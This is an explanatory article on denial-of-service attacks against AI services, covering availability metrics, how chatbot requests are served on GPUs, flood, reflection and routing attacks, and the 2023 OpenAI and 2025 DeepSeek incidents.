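# Availability attacks on AI systems: denial of service, traffic monitoring and automated incident response

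## What availability means and how an AI service answers a request

An availability attack is an attempt to make a computer service unusable for its users. It succeeds if the service stops answering, or answers so slowly that users give up, even if the attacker steals or alters nothing. AI services face these attacks like any other internet service, and they have some weak points of their own because a single question can tie up expensive hardware for a minute or more. The best-known AI services are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Each uses a large language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time. A company runs the model in a data centre and offers it over the internet.

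Security engineers usually divide what they protect into three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or the program's behavior. Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service gives a usable answer within an acceptable delay. A service can have one of these properties without another. For example, a chatbot that leaks its users' conversations may still answer every request.

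A denial-of-service (DoS) attack stops a service from answering its legitimate users. If the attack comes from many machines at once, it is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The attacker may send an enormous volume of traffic, a few requests that each take a lot of computing resources to answer, or one message that exploits a flaw in the software to crash it. A botched software update or a product launch that draws more customers than the servers can handle leaves users with the same error page, but these are not attacks because nobody intended the outage.

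### Measuring availability

AWS's *Availability*, part of the design guidance of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, defines the measure as the time a system was available for use divided by the total time. Planned maintenance counts against the figure on the strict reading, which AWS recommends, since customers will probably want the service during those hours too. To estimate availability in advance, engineers use two averages:

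A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average time a service runs normally before it fails. MTTR, the mean time to repair or recover, is the average time it then stays down. This includes the time to detection, which AWS's *Understanding availability* describes as the interval between the failure and the start of repairs. A service that runs for 150 days (3,600 hours) between failures and takes an hour to recover has an availability of 3,600 / 3,601, or 99.97%.

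An attacker can lower availability by causing failures more often or by making each one last longer. The formula also treats failures as if they happened at random times. This matters more under attack than in ordinary operation, because an attacker who can choose when a failure happens will choose a busy hour.

Engineers tend to describe availability by its number of nines. If a provider promises 99.9% availability, or three nines, its service may be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. The yearly figures below come from AWS.

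| Availability | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Downtime allowed in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes | 3 days 15 hours |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8 hours 45 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 5 minutes |

One overnight outage can use up such an allowance many times over. On 30 March 2026 the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek was down for 7 hours and 13 minutes, which its status page classed as a "major outage", according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* (2026). Those 433 minutes were about 1% of the month and ten times the monthly downtime allowed at 99.9% availability. To reach 99.9% with outages of that length, DeepSeek could have only one every 300 days. The service had more than 355 million users as of February, according to a South China Morning Post figure repeated by Jungco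 (2026) in *DeepSeek Outage Shakes AI Service Used by 355M Worldwide*. Earlier failures of the public chatbot had lasted no more than two hours, as Love (2026) noted in *DeepSeek suffers 7-hour disruption as startup prepares next-gen AI model*, although the interface for developers had been down for longer.

DeepSeek gave no cause for the outage, so it illustrates the effects of a failure but isn't evidence of an attack. Its length depends on whether degraded service is counted. IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2026), which reproduces the company's incident record and adds a summary, includes degraded service and puts the same incident at 10.3 hours, or 1.4% of March. Pingoru's *DeepSeek incident* (2026) records a separate failure that took the web chat down for 1 hour and 47 minutes the evening before.

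An operator can also measure availability by dividing successful responses by valid requests. AWS describes doing this in windows of one or five minutes and averaging the windows over a month. A window with no requests counts as 100% available. This is harmless when nobody is trying to use the service, but it can be very misleading when an upstream failure stops requests from arriving, because measured availability is then 100% while nobody can reach the service. To detect such failures, the operator also has to measure availability from outside the service.

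Published availability figures for AI services vary a good deal. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software calls its models, and 99.91% for ChatGPT, for December 2025 to March 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% for its API and 99.36% for the claude.ai website over the 90 days to 26 August, or roughly 12 and 14 hours of downtime. For the 90 days to late April, the API figure had been about 99.05%, or some 20 hours of downtime, which Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) called substandard for enterprise use. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies, since the periods differ and each company decides what to count. OpenAI adds that its figures are aggregates over all subscription tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. If one model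 out of a dozen fails for two hours, customers who depend on it have no service during that time, but the aggregate hardly changes.

### A second meaning of "availability attack"

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on how models learn from and respond to data, use the term more broadly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an "availability breakdown" in its taxonomy AI 100-2 as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to a system's services. This category includes inputs that make a model compute for far longer than normal, which are denial of service in the ordinary sense. It also includes poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's data or parameters during training. Availability poisoning indiscriminately degrades the model until it is too inaccurate to use.

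In an early example of availability poisoning described by NIST, researchers crafted spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail and put it into a spam filter's training data. The filter then flagged more genuine messages as spam, though it kept running and returned its results on time. This can fairly be called a loss of availability, because a filter that blocks everybody's mail is about as useful as one that is switched off. But NIST notes that operators can usually detect availability poisoning from a model's accuracy scores, and they can address it with cleaner data and more robust training. Operators facing a flood of traffic instead see delays and errors, and need to filter the traffic or find more capacity. In what follows, an availability attack means one that causes loss of service, so that an answer never arrives or arrives too late to use.

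NIST's taxonomy also leaves out attacks on the platforms that models run on, which it assigns to traditional cybersecurity. It therefore doesn't cover a flood of traffic that knocks out a chatbot's login page, even though the attack stops users from using the chatbot at all.

### The path of one request

A question typed into a chatbot's web page passes through a series of machines before it reaches a model, and each machine can run out of a resource it needs.

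The browser first needs the numerical address for the service's name. Unless it has a recent copy, it looks the address up in the domain name system, a directory spread over many operators' servers. Name servers have limited bandwidth and can answer only so many queries a second. If they fail, users may be unable to reach the service even though the rest of it is working.

Next the connection reaches an edge network, a set of data centres close to users that accept traffic for the service, set up encryption and discard plainly bogus traffic. The edge is limited by the bandwidth of its links and the processor time needed to handle packets and encryption. Behind it, a load balancer spreads requests over the available servers and records each open connection in a table with a fixed number of slots. A web page usually arrives in well under a second and can then free its slot, but a chatbot sends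 its answer as it writes it, so the connection may stay open for a minute. Attackers direct floods of traffic mostly at these outer stages.

An AI service can become unavailable without an attack. On 3 September 2026, a routing error kept some users from reaching ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for about 34 minutes, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Claude and Grok failed the same morning. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. No common cause has been publicly established.

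The service then checks who the user is and whether the account has quota left. These checks use processor time and database capacity, and they can fail while the models are working normally. On 24 August 2026 Anthropic listed two periods of login trouble, lasting six and eight minutes, separately from almost three hours of elevated errors on requests to the models. In November Anthropic (2026) reported that signing in with an Apple account on its iPhone app had been faulty for more than two and a half days, mainly for new accounts. People who signed up with Google or an email address could get in, so the service was unavailable to only some would-be users.

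A request that passes these checks joins a queue for the model. The queue can hold a limited number of requests, and users will only wait so long. When demand exceeds capacity, the service may reject requests with an "overloaded" error. Anthropic recorded errors of this kind on two of its models for four minutes on 10 November. Requests that aren't rejected wait for the scheduler, the program that chooses which requests go onto the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic). Each request then needs space in GPU memory and time on the chip to process the prompt and generate the answer.

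Since the answer depends on all of these stages, their availabilities multiply. In an AWS example, a system designed for 99.99% availability that depends on two others designed to the same standard reaches 99.97% overall. Eight stages in a row at 99.9% each would give 99.2%, or nearly six hours of downtime in 30 days, even though every stage met its target. Duplicating a component raises its availability. Two independent copies, each available 99.9% of the time, are both down only 0.1% × 0.1% of the time, which gives 99.9999% availability. This figure holds only if the copies fail independently, and an attacker who knows how to bring down one can try the same method on the other.

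### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are roughly word fragments. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides the model's work on a request into two phases. In the first, which engineers call prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known at the start, so the GPU can process them in parallel and make full use of its arithmetic units. In the second phase, decode, the model writes one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so these steps cannot run in parallel. Decoding stops when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a maximum length.

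To write the next token the model needs two sets of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every token so far. Recomputing them at each step would be wasteful, so the server stores them in GPU memory. This store is the KV cache. For OPT, an openly available model with 13 billion parameters, Kwon and colleagues work out the size for a single token as

2 (key and value) × 5,120 (width of the model) × 40 (layers) × 2 bytes ≈ 800 kilobytes.

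A conversation of 2,048 tokens, the longest that OPT can handle, therefore takes up 1.6 gigabytes. On a 40-gigabyte GPU, the model's parameters occupy about 65% of the memory, and close to 30%, or some 12 gigabytes, is available for the cache, which is enough for seven full-length conversations. Many newer models store less per token but accept far longer prompts. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites an input limit of one million tokens for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. At OPT's memory use per token, a prompt of that length would fill more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs.

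The length of an answer isn't known when a request arrives, so older serving systems set aside memory for the longest possible answer. This was safe but wasteful. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in such systems held actual token data. Their own system, vLLM, allocates memory in small blocks as an answer grows, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs, and it served two to four times as many requests at the same delay. By 2024 this had become an industry norm, according to the survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024). However, the server now admits more requests than it could hold if every answer ran to full length, so if too many run long, the memory fills up in the middle of their answers. The scheduler then has to hold back new requests or interrupt running ones, whose cache it either moves to slower memory or discards and later recomputes.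 Attackers can try to force this situation.

The other important way to save GPU time is batching, which means processing several requests together. The GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory in each decoding step, so producing a token for each of twenty requests takes little longer than producing one. Early systems kept a batch together until its longest answer was complete. With continuous batching, the server updates the batch after every step, replacing finished requests with waiting ones. A short request no longer has to wait for a long one to finish, provided there is memory for both.

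Users experience all this as two delays. The time to first token is the wait before an answer starts, and it depends on the queue and on the length of the prompt. The time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. It grows as the GPU gets more crowded, because each step has to read the KV cache of every request in the batch. For an answer of m tokens,

total time ≈ time to first token + (m − 1) × time per output token.

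If a language model takes half a second to produce the first token and 20 milliseconds for each one after it, a 1,000-token answer takes about 20.5 seconds. If heavy load doubles the time between tokens, the answer still starts after half a second but takes about 40.5 seconds. An operator who monitors only the time to the first token would miss this slowdown, so an "acceptable delay" for a language model needs a limit on both the time to the first token and the time between tokens.

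### How this differs from serving a web page

A web server can often prepare a page once and hand out copies, many of them from the edge network, with very little computation per visitor. Prompts mostly differ, so the model has to compute each answer afresh. Kwon and colleagues cited an estimate in 2023 that a language model request can cost ten times as much as a traditional keyword search. For availability, the variation between requests matters more than the average. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) represents a request as one or more prefill stages followed by one decode stage for every token of the answer. A 30-token reply therefore needs about 30 passes through the model and a 30,000-token reply about 30,000, though each appears as one request in the server's log.

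Requests to AI services vary widely in the length of their prompts and answers. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests that a commercial platform served over four months. Prompt lengths were roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve, and a small share of prompts were many times longer than the typical one. Most answers were short, but long ones were common enough to matter.

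The length of a prompt is a poor guide to the length of the answer. For the smallest models in the data, those with under 10 billion parameters, the median answer grew longer as prompts grew to about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, then fell by more than 60% for longer prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that very long prompts are often requests for a summary. In the large "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their network for each token, the median answer levelled off at about four times its starting length. Individual requests vary around these medians. An operator can limit the damage from any one request by setting a maximum length, but a limit high enough for legitimate long tasks still leaves a wide gap between the requests that use the least computation and those that use the most.

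Requests also arrive in bursts. Even in the steadiest group of models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the busiest 5% of seconds carried nearly 9.5% of the traffic, and for the smallest models the share reached 15 to 18% at times. The queueing paper cites a 213-day trace of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in which arrivals were burstier than those of ordinary cloud functions at the same average rate, and the burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. *Tropical* (2026), a scheduling paper, reports that varying prompt lengths make the flow of tokens even more erratic.

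A web company can handle a surge in traffic by adding ordinary processors, which are cheap and plentiful. A language model needs GPUs with enough memory to hold its parameters, and GPU memory has grown more slowly than computing speed. Kwon and colleagues point out that NVIDIA more than doubled computing speed from the A100 to the H100, while the maximum memory stayed at 80 gigabytes. A limit on requests per second, the usual safeguard for a website, gives a language model only weak protection, because ten long requests can take up more of a GPU than a thousand short ones.

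## Traffic floods and attacks on routing and names

An attacker who knows nothing about an AI service's model can still stop the service by disabling one of the stages a request passes through before it reaches the model. The attacks on OpenAI in November 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025 appeared to outsiders to be of this kind.

A network-layer attack floods links, routers or connection tables with packets, the small units in which data crosses the internet. An application-layer attack floods software with well-formed requests. Either can come from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by an attacker. Many current botnets descend from Mirai, a program that researchers discovered in 2016 and whose source code leaked that September. It breaks into home routers, cameras and video recorders through factory passwords and unpatched software, then uses each device to look for more,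 according to Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek*.

### Packet floods and SYN floods

In the simplest attack, the botnet's operator sends every device the target's address, and the devices transmit packets to it as fast as their connections allow. They often use UDP, a protocol in which the sender needs no prior agreement from the receiver. The streams converge on the link that leads to the target. A router that receives more packets than the link can carry has to drop the excess, and it has no way of knowing which packets came from real users. If it drops them at random, then

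share of packets delivered = link capacity / (legitimate traffic + attack traffic).

Suppose a link with a capacity of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) normally carries 2 Gbps, and an attack adds 98 Gbps. Only 10% of packets arrive. Most connections time out, because a web page takes dozens of packets and the sending computer slows down whenever some go missing. A firewall at the target can't help, because the packets have already filled the link by the time they reach it. Someone upstream with more capacity has to discard the attack packets.

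A flood can also exhaust processors. A router does about the same work for a small packet as for a large one, but a 1 Gbps link can carry roughly 1.5 million of the smallest packets a second, compared with about 80,000 full-size ones. Security companies therefore measure attacks in packets per second as well as bits per second.

The SYN flood needs much less traffic. Web connections mostly use TCP, a protocol that begins with an exchange of three packets. The user's computer sends a SYN packet to request a connection, the server replies with a SYN-ACK, and the user's computer confirms with an ACK. Between the second and third packets, the server stores a record of the half-open connection. An attacker sends a stream of SYN packets with forged sender addresses, so the confirmations never arrive and each record stays in memory until it times out.

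Suppose a server has room for 20,000 half-open connections and waits 60 seconds for each. An attacker can keep the table full with about 333 SYN packets a second (20,000 / 60), which takes less than a quarter of a megabit per second. Users then can't connect even though the link is almost empty. Modern servers can avoid this by encoding the connection details in the SYN-ACK itself and storing nothing until the ACK comes back. Attackers therefore need far larger SYN floods, which use up processor time or bandwidth.

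### Reflection and amplification

Every packet carries a sender's address, but the sender writes it, and some networks don't check that it is true. Reflection exploits this. The attacker sends a small query to a third party's server and gives the victim's address as the sender. The server, which is working as designed, sends its reply to the victim. If the reply is larger than the query, the attack is also amplified:

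attack bandwidth = query bandwidth × amplification factor.

Attackers can amplify a traffic flood with CLDAP, a protocol that computers use to look up entries in an organisation's directory. Cloudflare (2026), which filters traffic for more than 20% of the web, reported that CLDAP replies are tens to hundreds of times the size of the query. If replies are 50 times the size of the query, an attacker who can send 2 Gbps of queries directs 100 Gbps at the victim. Cloudflare estimates that this is enough to knock most unprotected data centres offline.

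The method only works with protocols that reply without first confirming the sender's address. TCP's opening exchange rules it out for ordinary web traffic, because a forged sender never returns the confirmation. Attackers instead use UDP services such as the domain name system (DNS), NTP, which sets computer clocks, SSDP, which home devices use to announce themselves, and memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory. They switch between services quickly. Attacks using CLDAP, another UDP protocol, rose by 580% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 0.05% of network-layer attacks in the third, while DNS amplification grew by 215%.

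Reflection hides the attacker because the victim sees only the addresses of the servers that replied. But the traffic is fairly easy to recognise. A chatbot's web server does not need thousands of unrequested clock readings, so an upstream network can discard them all with one simple rule.

### Floods of requests

Filtering is harder when each request looks like one a customer might send. In an HTTP flood, the attacker's machines complete the TCP handshake, set up encryption and request a page or call an API. They can't forge their addresses because they need the server's replies to finish connecting. Many attackers therefore send their requests through proxies, which forward the traffic under their own addresses.

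Proxies also spread requests across many addresses. If 5,000 proxies each send one request every two seconds, a server receives 2,500 requests a second, although no single address sends more than a busy office might. A per-address limit strict enough to stop this would also block real users who share an address. Attackers may vary each request slightly so that the edge network can't answer from a stored copy, or target login pages, where each attempt requires a database lookup. Rapid Reset, a flaw in the web protocol HTTP/2 disclosed in 2023, let attackers produce such floods with even fewer resources.

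An HTTP flood can make a chatbot unavailable without reaching the model. Requests without valid accounts fail at the login check, but enough of them will also stop real users from logging in. If the attacker has accounts, or the service answers visitors who haven't signed in, each request can take up seconds of GPU time, so a much smaller flood is enough.

A DNS flood prevents users from finding a service by overloading its authoritative name servers, which hold the official addresses for the service's name. A botnet sends these servers queries until they can't answer any more. DNS amplification also produces a lot of DNS traffic, but it exploits name servers to attack any machine the attacker chooses.

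When a flood takes down a service's name servers, users lose access gradually because internet providers keep copies of recent DNS answers for a fixed time. If that time is five minutes, some users lose the service at once and the rest over the next five minutes. The service's own servers run normally but receive less and less traffic. One flood can also make many companies unreachable if they share a name-server provider. In October 2016 a Mirai botnet attacked the provider Dyn, and many people could no longer reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. DNS floods made up 40.0% of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare recorded in the second quarter of 2026, up from 25.7% in the first.

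### Diverting traffic

An attacker can also make a service unreachable by diverting its users' traffic. The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. BGP itself has no way to check that a network is entitled to announce a block.

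When announcements overlap, routers follow the one that covers the smallest block containing the destination address. Suppose a company announces a block of 1,024 addresses, and another network falsely announces 256 of them. Every router that accepts the false announcement will send traffic for those 256 addresses to the wrong network, however far away it is. That network may discard the traffic, so that users get an error, or run an imitation of the service. Encryption usually exposes an imitation, because the browser warns that the site can't prove its identity, but the real service is still unavailable.

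In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of YouTube's addresses as its own, intending to block the site only inside Pakistan. The announcement leaked to an international carrier, which passed it on, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and got no answer. In April 2018, attackers deliberately announced addresses belonging to Amazon's name servers. For about two hours, the attackers' servers answered some of the queries meant for Amazon's and directed MyEtherWallet customers to a fake copy of the cryptocurrency site.

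Attackers can get a similar result without manipulating BGP. They can steal the password to the account a company uses to manage its domain name and change the address listed there, or cause a provider's name server to store a false answer. Even after the company corrects the record, users may still be sent to the wrong address until the stored copies expire.

As a partial defence, the holder of an address block can publish a signed statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict it. This stops errors like the YouTube one where networks perform the check, but it doesn't stop an attacker who falsely claims to be on the path to the rightful network. Diversions are also hard to notice, since the operators of a diverted service see only a fall in traffic.

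The attacks on OpenAI and DeepSeek, as security companies and prosecutors describe them, flooded the services with traffic rather than diverting traffic elsewhere. News coverage described ChatGPT's routing error in September 2026 as a fault, not an attack.

### How many attacks, and how large

Cloudflare (2026) stopped 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8,200 an hour. This was 208% more than the 5.9 million of a year earlier. It brought the total for the first nine months of 2026 to 41.4 million, including 23.2 million in the first half. ITdaily's *Cloudflare records 31.4 Tbps attack record in quarterly report* gives a total of 34.4 million for the whole of 2025.

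Nearly all of these attacks were small and brief. In the third quarter, 98% stayed below 1 Gbps, which Cloudflare regards as typical of "booter" services, websites that rent out short attacks. Cloudflare estimates that 0.1 Gbps can overwhelm an unprotected server. Its own network has a capacity of 500 terabits per second (Tbps), or 500,000 Gbps, so a 1 Gbps attack makes no difference to it. An AI company behind such a network is therefore safe from most floods unless the attacker finds its data centre's address and attacks the data centre directly.

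Attack counts depend heavily on which company is counting. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that NetScout, another security company, recorded 9.1 million attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare's figure for the same months was two and a half times as high. The two companies protect different customers, and there is no natural rule for deciding whether a flood that pauses for a minute and resumes is one attack or two. A company that gains customers will also see more attacks. The threefold rise at Cloudflare is large enough that attackers have probably become more active, but it doesn't mean that the average website faces three times the risk.

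The largest attacks grew even faster during 2025. The record was 7.3 Tbps in mid-May (Yoachimik, 2025, *Defending the Internet*). It had risen to 29.7 Tbps by the end of the third quarter, and in November a 35-second attack reached 31.4 Tbps (Paganini, 2026, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*). Neither of Cloudflare's two reports on 2026 lists a larger attack, so the record appears to stand.

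Most of these figures come from Cloudflare, which sells protection against floods, but other companies have measured attacks of similar size. Microsoft recorded one of 15.72 Tbps against a single address in Australia on 24 October 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Mitigates the Largest Cloud DDoS Attack Ever Recorded* (2025). It came from more than 500,000 addresses, an average of about 31 megabits per second each. Many home connections can send that much, and the owner of a hijacked router might notice only a slow connection.

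The attack on Microsoft's customer came from Aisuru, the botnet behind several of the records. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated that it controlled one to four million devices. Distributors rented out parts of it for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Infected devices in American homes sent enough traffic to disrupt their own internet providers, even when the target was elsewhere. In October 2025 Aisuru's operators used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could infect devices protected by a home network, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

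On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers that the operators used to control the botnets, while Canadian and German police targeted the operators. The four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, and Aisuru alone had issued over 200,000 attack commands, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

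Cloudflare counted 130 network-layer attacks above 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. It suggested that the seizures may explain the fall, but the number had first risen sixfold in the three months after them, which fits this explanation poorly. One possible reason for the rise is that the seizures cut the devices off from their operators but didn't repair them. KrebsOnSecurity reported that by March several newer botnets were already copying Kimwolf's way of spreading and competing for the same devices, and Cloudflare has since named two more variants, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot.

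Another police action, Operation PowerOFF, targeted more than 75,000 users of booter services across 21 countries, took down 53 domains and led to four arrests. Cloudflare thought it might have contributed to a decline in attack traffic after April. But there were more of the short, small attacks typical of these services in the third quarter than in the average quarter of the first half, so the effect on that market was modest or temporary.

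### Attack traffic against AI companies

Figures specific to AI companies are scarce. Yoachimik and Pacheco found, from a sample of leading services, that HTTP attack traffic against generative AI companies rose by as much as 347% in September 2025.

A rise of 347% means that traffic reached about four and a half times its earlier level, but it is hard to say more without knowing that level. If a service received 2 million hostile requests in August, it would have received about 9 million in September. An attack at one million requests a second delivers that many in nine seconds, and about 4% of the HTTP attacks Cloudflare saw that quarter were faster. A 347% rise could also describe a service that went from one serious attack a month to continuous attack.

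The figure is a maximum ("as much as"), so it may describe one company on the list, while the others saw little change or a fall. Yoachimik and Pacheco didn't name the companies or say how many there were. Across all industries, the number of HTTP attacks fell by 41% that quarter, so AI companies may have been an exception, or one of them may have been attacked unusually heavily for a month. The figure counts traffic that Cloudflare identified as hostile. It doesn't measure harm, and users may not have noticed any of the traffic.

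The report links the increase to public worry about AI, citing a British opinion poll and a legal review from the same month. Its only evidence for the link is the timing. The attackers could equally have wanted money or chosen their targets because they were well known.

### OpenAI, November 2023

ChatGPT began to fail intermittently on 7 November 2023, a day after OpenAI presented new products at its first developer conference. The Stack reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, at first suggested that interest in the products had far exceeded the company's expectations. This was plausible for a service with about 100 million weekly users.

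The problems grew worse on 8 November. OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) records the company's updates, in Pacific time. OpenAI began investigating at 12:03 and applied a fix at 12:41, but at 17:23 it was still seeing outages. At 19:49 it attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident at 13:21 the next day, 25 hours and 18 minutes after opening it. The outages were intermittent, so users lost less time than that. They affected ChatGPT and the API, and some users saw a message that the service was at capacity. Kelly's *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack* reports that OpenAI told CNN no user information had been compromised.

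OpenAI's wording was cautious, and the company named no attacker. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram, a messaging service, the same day. It said it had chosen OpenAI because the company had explored investments in Israel. Bloomberg News, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, could not verify the claim. The group often supported its claims with links to Check Host, a website that tests whether other sites are responding. Such a test can show that a site is down, but not who brought it down.

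Stronger evidence came in October 2024, when American prosecutors unsealed charges against two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that Ahmed Omer or an accomplice used the group's server to attack OpenAI on 7 and 8 November, causing "significant disruption" to ChatGPT. These dates match both the first partial outages and the major one. The indictment also alleges an attack on 6 January 2024 against the API address of the chatbot Grok but doesn't describe the effects.

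These are allegations, not court findings, and the passages on OpenAI include no traffic figures. But the prosecutors had more evidence than Telegram posts. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that authorities had arrested the brothers and seized the group's servers in March 2024.

According to KrebsOnSecurity, the group used rented cloud servers rather than a botnet of hacked devices. The servers passed its commands to thousands of open proxies that other people had left misconfigured, and the proxies sent the requests to the victim. The security company CrowdStrike found that the group usually overwhelmed API endpoints, the addresses where software sends its requests, with bogus requests for data. This would be an HTTP flood through proxies, which fits OpenAI's description of the traffic, although OpenAI never published the details.

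In 2023 many security researchers thought Anonymous Sudan was a front for Russian hackers. SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* reported that the group didn't appear to have any ties to Sudan. The FBI's account contradicts this and also casts doubt on the political motive. Investigators describe the famous attacks as advertisements for a service that the brothers sold for as little as $150 a day. An outage at the world's best-known chatbot would have advertised it well, whatever the group thought about Israel.

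### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and within days had the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, Beijing time, it announced that its services had suffered "large-scale malicious attacks". It restricted new registrations to people with Chinese mobile numbers, and the disruption lasted several days. DeepSeek didn't say what kind of attack it was or who was responsible, and it didn't respond to questions from TechTarget (2025).

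The details come from Chinese security companies, which observed the attacks from outside and sell protection against such attacks. XLab, a laboratory at Qianxin, gave its findings to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which published them in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). NSFOCUS published its own in *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025). The table compares the two companies' findings, with XLab's later ones in the last row.

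| January 2025 | XLab | NSFOCUS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 4, 6, 7 and 13 | Suspected HTTP floods through proxies | No attacks reported |
| 20 | Mainly SSDP and NTP reflection | NTP and SSDP reflection against the chat service |
| 22–26 | Mainly SSDP and NTP reflection, with a few HTTP floods | Reflection against the chat service on the 25th and the API on the 25th and 26th |
| 27–28 | Mainly HTTP floods through proxies, in much greater numbers | Reflection against the API on both days, and against the chat service and main website on the 28th |
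| 30 | Two botnets join the attack | No attacks reported |

XLab and NSFOCUS agree that attackers used reflection against DeepSeek between 20 and 26 January. On the 27th and 28th, when the service was in the most trouble, XLab saw a switch to HTTP floods, which it considered much harder to defend against, while NSFOCUS reported only more reflection. Both may be right, because a company that monitors the servers attackers use for reflection will detect reflection attacks but may miss requests sent through proxies. DeepSeek's logs could show how much of each kind of traffic arrived, but the company hasn't described them.

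XLab's accounts also differ from each other. A day after describing the early HTTP floods, an XLab expert told the same newspaper that the attacks had begun with reflection, that HTTP floods had joined them on 28 January and that botnets had followed (Global Times, *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*, 2025). This second account describes a steadier escalation from easy methods to difficult ones than the first supports, because it leaves out the suspected proxy attacks of early January. Perhaps XLab thought those attacks too minor or too uncertain to count.

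NSFOCUS found that the attack waves it timed against the API from 25 to 27 January lasted 35 minutes on average, and the two against the chat service lasted more than an hour. On 28 January DeepSeek moved its main website name to a new address. New attacks began at 13:12 the same day, and NSFOCUS took the speed of this response as a sign of a professional team. The speed seems weak evidence of that, because a public service has to publish its new address in the domain name system, where attackers can look it up just as customers do. A tool that attacks a name instead of a fixed address would follow the move automatically.

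The geographical evidence is weak as well. NSFOCUS listed the United States (20% of the attack infrastructure), Britain (17%) and Australia (9%) as the leading sources. But in a reflection attack, the visible sources are other people's servers, which reply to forged queries and may be nowhere near the attacker. XLab found that all the addresses behind an accompanying wave of password-guessing were American, but about half were exits from virtual private networks, which people use to hide their location. It also reported that the attacks on 28 January peaked between three and four in the morning in Beijing, when it was afternoon on the American east coast, but an attacker anywhere could have scheduled them for that time.

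In the early hours of 30 January, XLab saw two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, join the attack on DeepSeek. They attacked in two waves, at one and two o'clock, using 16 control servers, and the number of attack commands was more than 100 times that of the wave two days earlier. Both botnets derive from Mirai and carry out attacks for pay, and each was attacking more than 100 targets a day. XLab concluded that somebody had hired them. The number of commands is a poor measure of the traffic that reached DeepSeek, because one command may activate a few devices or many thousands.

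It is also unclear how much of the disruption the attacks caused. Antiy, which analysed both botnets' software, pointed out that DeepSeek's users and API calls were growing exponentially and that its systems were already running close to their limits. A flood that would barely affect a company with spare capacity could have overloaded DeepSeek. New users might well have met errors that week even without an attack.

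American federal agents arrested Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, on 6 August 2025 on suspicion of running Rapper Bot, one of the two botnets, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported. The botnet consisted of tens of thousands of hacked devices, which prosecutors say he and an accomplice rented to extortionists. Its attacks averaged two to three terabits, and its victims were in more than 80 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. Engadget's *Prosecutors charge man who allegedly used botnet to take down X* reports that prosecutors attributed more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims to the botnet since April 2025. That count begins more than two months after the attack on DeepSeek, and the evidence connecting the botnet to DeepSeek comes from XLab. XLab has some credibility on botnets, since the US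 Justice Department thanked it for its help with the seizures of March 2026.

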